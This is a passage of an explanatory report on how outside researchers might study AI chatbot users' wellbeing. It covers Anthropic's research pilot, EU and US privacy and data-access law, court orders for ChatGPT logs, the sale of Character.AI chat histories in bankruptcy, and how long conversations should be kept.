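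According to Anthropic's summary, fewer than 5% of clusters were affected in every study, but this excludes the facet Anthropic removed from Oxford's results. If Oxford had, hypothetically, used ten facets with equal numbers of clusters, counting the removed facet would have raised the affected share to about 13%.

### What was slow and what went wrong

Anthropic published the pilot's first results in late August, about six months after the partnerships began. Only Stanford had a finished write-up by then. Anthropic found that the process was slow by its own standards and took a lot of staff time. It does not yet know whether it can run many such studies at once.

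The privacy reviews caused much of the difficulty. Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions many times over several weeks as they see what Clio produces. Outside partners would have needed a new privacy review for each round of results, which Anthropic judged unworkable. So the partners had to refine their questions on WildChat, which proved a poor guide to real Claude conversations.

The Oxford team lost an entire facet, and Anthropic suspected that a misphrased prompt was the cause. The team could not read the conversations to see what had gone wrong. If the faulty descriptions had been plausible, the mistake might have been published.

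Wellbeing studies are especially prone to this because questions about feelings are harder to word than questions about topics. A small private trial could catch many of these errors. Before the full run, Anthropic could run a partner's questions on 500 Claude conversations that users had agreed to let researchers read, and let the partner compare the answers with the text.

The pilot's design also ruled out some of the most important questions about dependence. Each study drew its own sample from a fixed period, so no partner could follow the same users from month to month. An outside team could have counted conversations like the ones Marta had in May, but could not have learned that she had barely used Claude in March. Anthropic's privacy analysis relies partly on the samples being separate, and the company would revisit that analysis if it supported research that followed users over time.

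### Can anyone check the company's figures?

In August 2026, the month the pilot's results appeared, critics complained that AI companies release only the usage data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Shayne Longpre, who works with her, added that no single company's report gives a complete picture.

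Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed its estimates of severe distress, and Anthropic staff helped write the study of conversations that could distort users' beliefs. But outsiders can't tell what else the companies have measured but not published.

Corroboration matters most when a finding suits the company that publishes it. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that, among about 2,000 Claude users, how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. This may well be right, since Anthropic cites similar findings about earlier technologies, such as video games. It is also a convenient conclusion for a company that earns money when people use Claude. To find out whether it holds, another team would have to repeat the study with its own participants or obtain the original answers and usage records.

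The pilot addresses part of the criticism, because outside researchers chose the questions, had a contractual right to publish unfavorable findings, and worked with data that anyone can now download. Stanford's published details have already let readers correct Anthropic's headline about consequential tasks.

But the pilot does not provide the independent source that Reuel asked for. Anthropic drew the samples, ran its own model on them and decided which clusters to release. The partners had to trust that the samples were random and that Claude had labelled the conversations correctly. There is no sign that Anthropic manipulated anything, but the partners would have found it very hard to notice if it had, or if a bug had dropped every conversation longer than 100 messages.

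Reuel and Longpre's AI Observatory is a public platform that combines seven existing datasets. It contains 24,521 conversations with 52 models from between 2023 and 2025, which about 5,000 people agreed to share. The conversations come from several companies' assistants, and no company selected them, so the platform is a useful check on common kinds of use, though people who share their chats may not be typical.

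The collection is far too small to check the rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, the collection would contain about 19 such conversations, spread across dozens of models. Its conversations also average only three or four exchanges, while delusions and dependence tend to develop over much longer conversations.

In a better check, several thousand volunteers could export their chats to an outside team and also let Anthropic run a classifier on their accounts. If the outside team labelled the exports and got the same totals as the classifier, readers would have good reason to trust the classifier and the way Anthropic handles its data. The comparison would not prove that Anthropic's ordinary samples are random. To establish that, an auditor would have to draw a sample from the company's systems.

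### Joint studies and data rooms

Some outside researchers work with a company's staff. The Harvard economist David Deming helped analyse how people use ChatGPT, and the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of its 2.6 billion daily messages. The analysis left out minors, so it doesn't show how much the youngest users rely on ChatGPT. A respected academic can improve such a study and object to misleading claims, but readers still depend on the company's choice of data.

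The MIT researchers who ran a trial with OpenAI had more access, because they received the text of participants' chats, but only from volunteers. A company can also give researchers grants, which help those who collect their own data but don't by themselves provide access to the company's logs.

A secure data room is a middle option in which researchers analyse records on a controlled computer, often remotely, but cannot copy them out. Staff check each table before releasing it. If the room held conversation logs, a researcher could reword a question ten times in an afternoon and read enough examples to measure its error rate. This would have spared the partners in Anthropic's pilot much of their trouble with WildChat.

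The drawback of a data room is that more people would read private conversations. A researcher can't copy the details of Marta's divorce out of the room, but she can remember them, and she might know Pavel. A data room could reduce this risk by showing researchers only labels by default, and showing the full text of conversations only if the user had agreed to it. An outside body should run the room or at least control the sampling. If the company did both, Reuel's objection would still apply.

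### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law gives researchers a way to seek data without relying on a company's goodwill. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request data from these services to study "systemic risks", meaning serious harms that the services may cause across society.

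On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. So as of early December 2026, researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain ChatGPT data, but they could soon request it for studies of distress or dependence.

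A national regulator, rather than the company, decides who qualifies for access. *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), from Poland's regulator UKE, lists membership of an independent scientific institution and a lack of commercial ties among the criteria. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's regulator Coimisiún na Meán, adds that the data must be limited in scope, necessary for the research and proportionate to it. The regulator also determines how researchers get access. According to VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), it can require a secure processing environment, which is the legal form of a data room.

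It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the designation applies to the part that retrieves information but not to the chat function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the question as open. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function.

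Wellbeing research depends heavily on whether the law covers conversations in which the assistant never searches the web. If someone asked ChatGPT to search the web for ways to end her life, the law would probably cover the record. It might not cover an hour-long conversation in which she told ChatGPT that she had nobody to talk to and it never searched for anything.

Companies can also object to a request. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that the regulator and the researcher have little chance of verifying such an objection, partly because companies' data inventories need not be complete. If an inventory omits a table of emotional labels, a researcher may not know to ask for it.

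Researchers without this approval have a separate right to data that is public on a service's interface. Such data is useful for studying posts on a social network, but it would reveal almost nothing about how ChatGPT affects the people who confide in it, because those chats are private.

OpenAI has published no error rates for the classifier it used to estimate how many users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A sensible early request would be for the results of any tests of that classifier, along with its definitions and weekly totals. Researchers could use these to tell whether the true figure is closer to half a million people or two million, without seeing any conversations or exposing any individual user.

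## Consent, privacy law and demands for stored conversations

Adding noise to a weekly total can completely hide a user like Marta, but the conversations behind it are still on the developer's servers. A court, the police or a company that buys the business can ask for those conversations, which the noise does not protect. Privacy law limits when a developer may analyse conversations and how long it may keep them, which also affects how much anyone else can obtain.

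### European rules on analysing chats

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes data about an identifiable person. The UK has kept very similar rules, so Marta has much the same protection in Inverness. The company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must also keep to the purposes for which it collected the data.

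Marta wrote to the assistant for help with a solicitor's letter, so using her messages to study her loneliness is a new purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the company has suitable safeguards. It is less clear when a company's study of its own product counts as scientific research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed what the term means in draft guidelines in April 2026. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* describes the guidelines.

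Health data have stricter protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids companies to process them without an exemption, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that permits the research. A classifier can create health data from ordinary chat. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even when the medicine is only probably for the customer. A flag for possible psychosis is a similar guess about an account holder, so developers should expect it to count as health data even if it is wrong. It is less clear whether a flag for ordinary loneliness would count.

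These rules still apply when software reads the chats. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) treats anonymising data as itself a use of personal data, which needs its own legal basis, and an Article 9 exemption if the data include health information. The regulators presume that the earlier basis carries over when the purpose stays the same, but answering Marta and studying her are different purposes. They also cite a ruling that a dataset mixing sensitive and other data gets the stricter protection if the company can't process the sensitive part separately. Almost any large sample of chats mentions somebody's illness, so the stricter protection could apply to nearly every wellbeing study.

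### Three tests for anonymous results

The GDPR does not cover results that are truly anonymous. The EDPB's draft has three tests for deciding whether results are anonymous. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Test | Data pass if | A result that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of details relates to one person | A table of weekly labels with one row per user, even without names |
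| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other information about the same person | A row giving a user's job, town and month of moving |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | A count showing that the classifier flagged all 12 nurses on a ward |

Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, and may still turn out to be anonymous.

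For the third test, the EDPB suggests producing the results twice, with and without one person's record. If a reader could draw the same conclusion about that person both times, the conclusion did not come from her record. The test therefore allows findings about groups, such as nurses on night shifts. Differential privacy also allows them, and it sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the results.

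The same data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. A journalist might learn nothing about Marta from a cluster description that the developer could trace to her chat. The developer would then still have its GDPR duties. Under the draft, the results a company publishes can count as anonymous even if it keeps every conversation that produced them.

The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes partners, friends and colleagues, as well as rogue employees and intelligence agencies. The EDPB warns companies against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. Companies may, however, weigh the effort of an attack against the value of what it would reveal. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that planting conversations in Clio is too much work for the reward. Anthropic can cite the difficulty of the attack, but it can't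 assume that nobody would want to try.

The UK's data protection regulator recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which checks whether a reasonably competent person could identify someone by using the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries, without hacking or other crimes. In its basic form, the test assumes an intruder with no prior knowledge of the person, so it doesn't cover people such as Pavel. Neither does Anthropic's threat model, which draws on British guidance. A developer publishing wellbeing results should also test whether people who know a few private facts about a volunteer could identify that volunteer from the results.

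The EDPB's tests could still change. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) reports that the public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October.

### Health privacy in the United States

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. If an American tells a therapist that she has stopped sleeping, HIPAA normally protects the therapist's notes, but it usually does not protect a chatbot's log of the same statement. Kwesi and colleagues cite research showing that many users wrongly believe HIPAA covers what they tell a chatbot.

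State laws fill some of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm, and requires consent to collect it for anything beyond the service a person asked for. Illinois and Nevada prohibit mental health treatment by AI, and New York has notification rules for companion chatbots that respond to emotion. But Kwesi and colleagues point out that state laws on AI and mental health mostly target services that claim to offer such care, or the professionals who use them, so they largely do not cover people who confide in a general assistant.

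For many American users, the main limit on wellbeing research is therefore the company's own privacy policy. Regulators can act against a company that breaks the promises in its policy, but if the policy is vague, they have little to enforce.

### Opting out and opting in

The best-known privacy setting on an assistant controls whether the company may train models on a user's chats. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that consumers can change this in their settings, and that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose, with the switch preset to allow training. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they didn't. Google's Gemini app saved chats for 18 months by default in 2025. Under these 2025 terms, all three companies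 relied on users to opt out.

A setting that lets users opt out of training may not affect wellbeing analysis. OpenAI excluded people who had opted out of training from Signals, its public dataset, but a company could still run a distress classifier on their chats without training a model. A separate setting for research would make the choice clearer.

Opt-out data usually represent users better than opt-in data, though people who are ashamed of what they have written may well refuse more often under either system. As an invented example, suppose 20% of ordinary users opt out of a study and 40% of those in distress do. The measured rate of distress would be about three quarters of the true rate. If the study were opt-in, and 10% of ordinary users agreed but only 5% of those in distress, the measured rate would be about half the true rate.

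European law restricts the choice because explicit consent requires a clear statement from the user, so silence or a setting that is on by default would not be enough. A developer that relies on consent to infer health information has to accept a smaller, less typical sample. It could partly offset this by comparing volunteers with other users on details that are not sensitive, such as how often they use the assistant.

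### Court orders for ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build their AI systems. The newspaper wanted to see what ChatGPT had produced for users, so private conversations became evidence in a copyright case.

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it, but the order made it keep deleted chats from free accounts and most paid ones, though not from Enterprise and Edu customers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed between OpenAI and the news organisations suing it, ended this requirement for new chats from 26 September 2025.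 OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It may therefore still hold a copy of a conversation about suicide that an American user deleted in June 2025.

The news organisations also wanted to read conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) describes what followed. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her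 decision on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied.

Wang accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs. Conversations unrelated to news could still be relevant because OpenAI claimed fair use of the articles. Stein added that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded.

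These safeguards reduce the risk, but the other side still received a great deal of private text. If one in 2,000 of the conversations contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, the rate OpenAI has estimated for messages, the sample would include about 10,000 such conversations. Removing names would not reliably hide who wrote them, as the experiments on forum users and interviewed scientists showed. OpenAI added access controls to stop the Times from copying irrelevant conversations, but the newspapers' lawyers could still examine the kind of text that academics in Anthropic's research pilot were not allowed to see.

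The demands continued in March 2026, when Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its ability to search them. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial. Other developers can face similar demands. OpenAI writes that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million conversations in a separate lawsuit.

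Police may already have the text of a conversation and want to identify the user. In October 2025 Forbes reported that US investigators who knew some of a suspect's ChatGPT prompts had used a warrant to request details of the account from OpenAI. Removing names from a research copy does not protect users from such a request, because the company's main records still link the prompts to the account.

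### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put substantially all its assets up for sale or licence (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), including its users' chat histories.

Character.AI users had reason to think their chats would stay private. Smalley writes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted the chatbot telling users it would share nothing without their permission. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested the company could sell at least some users' chats. According to the filing, the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

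On 16 November, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a $10 million deal for Character.ai. Rijo reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the deal depended on a court order to move users' chats without asking them again. The draft contract contained none of the nine user data conditions requested by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

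North Carolina's attorney general announced on 30 November that the court had since ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that he and 41 other attorneys general had objected to the sale, which covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts. Jones argued in an opinion piece, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knew how the company had built them.

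Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the winning bid at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. The sale was not final in early December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month.

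Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will run the service, and that the chats have to move so users can keep their accounts and characters. This benefits people who want to continue. But the buyer could have asked each user to agree first, and the company could have deleted the chats of those who didn't. The deal also excludes under-18s' accounts, which protects children only if the company knows their age. The chats of a 13-year-old who registered as an adult could be transferred with everyone else's.

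Research records could change hands in the same way. If a developer had stored labels such as "potentially dependent" with users' accounts, a buyer might acquire a list of the users most attached to its assistant. Deleting the link between labels and accounts when a study ends would prevent this.

### What California makes companies report

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them broadly enough that some general assistants may be covered, since the definition turns on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From 1 July 2027, operators must report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

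- how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- their procedures for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users in prohibited ways

The reports must leave out personal information, and the office will publish the data. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

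The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 1,500 users in crisis and make one referral for each person they detect. A company that detects 90% of them reports 1,350 referrals, while one that detects 30% reports 450 and looks safer. The count could also include 20 referrals of the same person. The figures would be more useful if companies also reported the number of users, the number of different people referred and the classifier's error rates, none of which would require anyone's name.

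SB 243 does not require companies to report rates of loneliness or dependence, or what happened to people after a referral, so a company could comply fully without learning whether its chatbot improved or harmed anyone's wellbeing.

### Whether privacy controls change what people write

People may confide more when they feel in control of their data. Kwesi and colleagues surveyed people about nine privacy and security controls drawn from an audit of 87 chatbot apps, with each respondent rating four. Being able to delete what they had disclosed increased respondents' willingness to confide more than opting out of training or keeping all processing on their own device did. This held whether they imagined discussing anxiety, depression or relationship trouble.

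Participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues found the more technical controls hard to understand. The researchers did not test differential privacy or sealed hardware, but both are at least as hard to explain as processing data on a phone. A developer could therefore protect its users much better without making them any more willing to speak openly.

The study probably overstates how much the controls matter. Participants compared a chatbot with a control to one without it, which drew their attention to a feature they might otherwise never notice. They all used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly, so the study left out people whose privacy fears had kept them away. A developer could get better evidence by showing a prominent delete button to a random half of its users and comparing how often a classifier found emotional disclosures in each half.

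Some participants doubted that deletion would remove their chats, or what a company had inferred from them. The May 2025 court order shows that such doubts can be justified. Kwesi and colleagues also cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people given more control take greater risks with what they reveal. If a delete button encourages someone to describe her suicidal thoughts and a court then stops the deletion, she is more exposed than she would have been without the button.

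### How long to keep conversations

Deleting conversations sooner reduces what anyone can steal, demand or buy. If a developer receives the same number of conversations every day, keeping them for 30 days instead of five years cuts the number stored by a factor of about 61. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned during the Times case that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, would increase the risk of a breach.

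A deletion schedule stops protecting users if a court suspends it. The 2025 order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. Most consumers can't get the same protection from an assistant that lets them return to old chats.

Deleting conversations quickly makes research on dependence harder. If a developer deleted everything after 30 days, a researcher looking at Marta's chats at the end of May could not see that in March she had asked only about recipes and rotas. Researchers also could not run a better classifier on the old conversations to check whether a rise in distress was real.

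A developer can avoid much of this loss by labeling conversations before deleting them and keeping only each person's weekly totals under a random code, as in an opt-in cohort. The totals would remain personal data, and probably health data if they recorded signs of illness, so the developer would need a legal basis for keeping them and a date for deleting them. It could keep noisy totals for the whole population indefinitely.

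The provider would still need the original text of some chats to compare old and new classifiers. It could ask a few thousand users for permission to keep their chats for several years, explain that a court might demand them, and delete everyone else's on the normal schedule. The volunteers would not be typical users, but running both classifiers on their chats would show how much of a change in the figures came from the new classifier.
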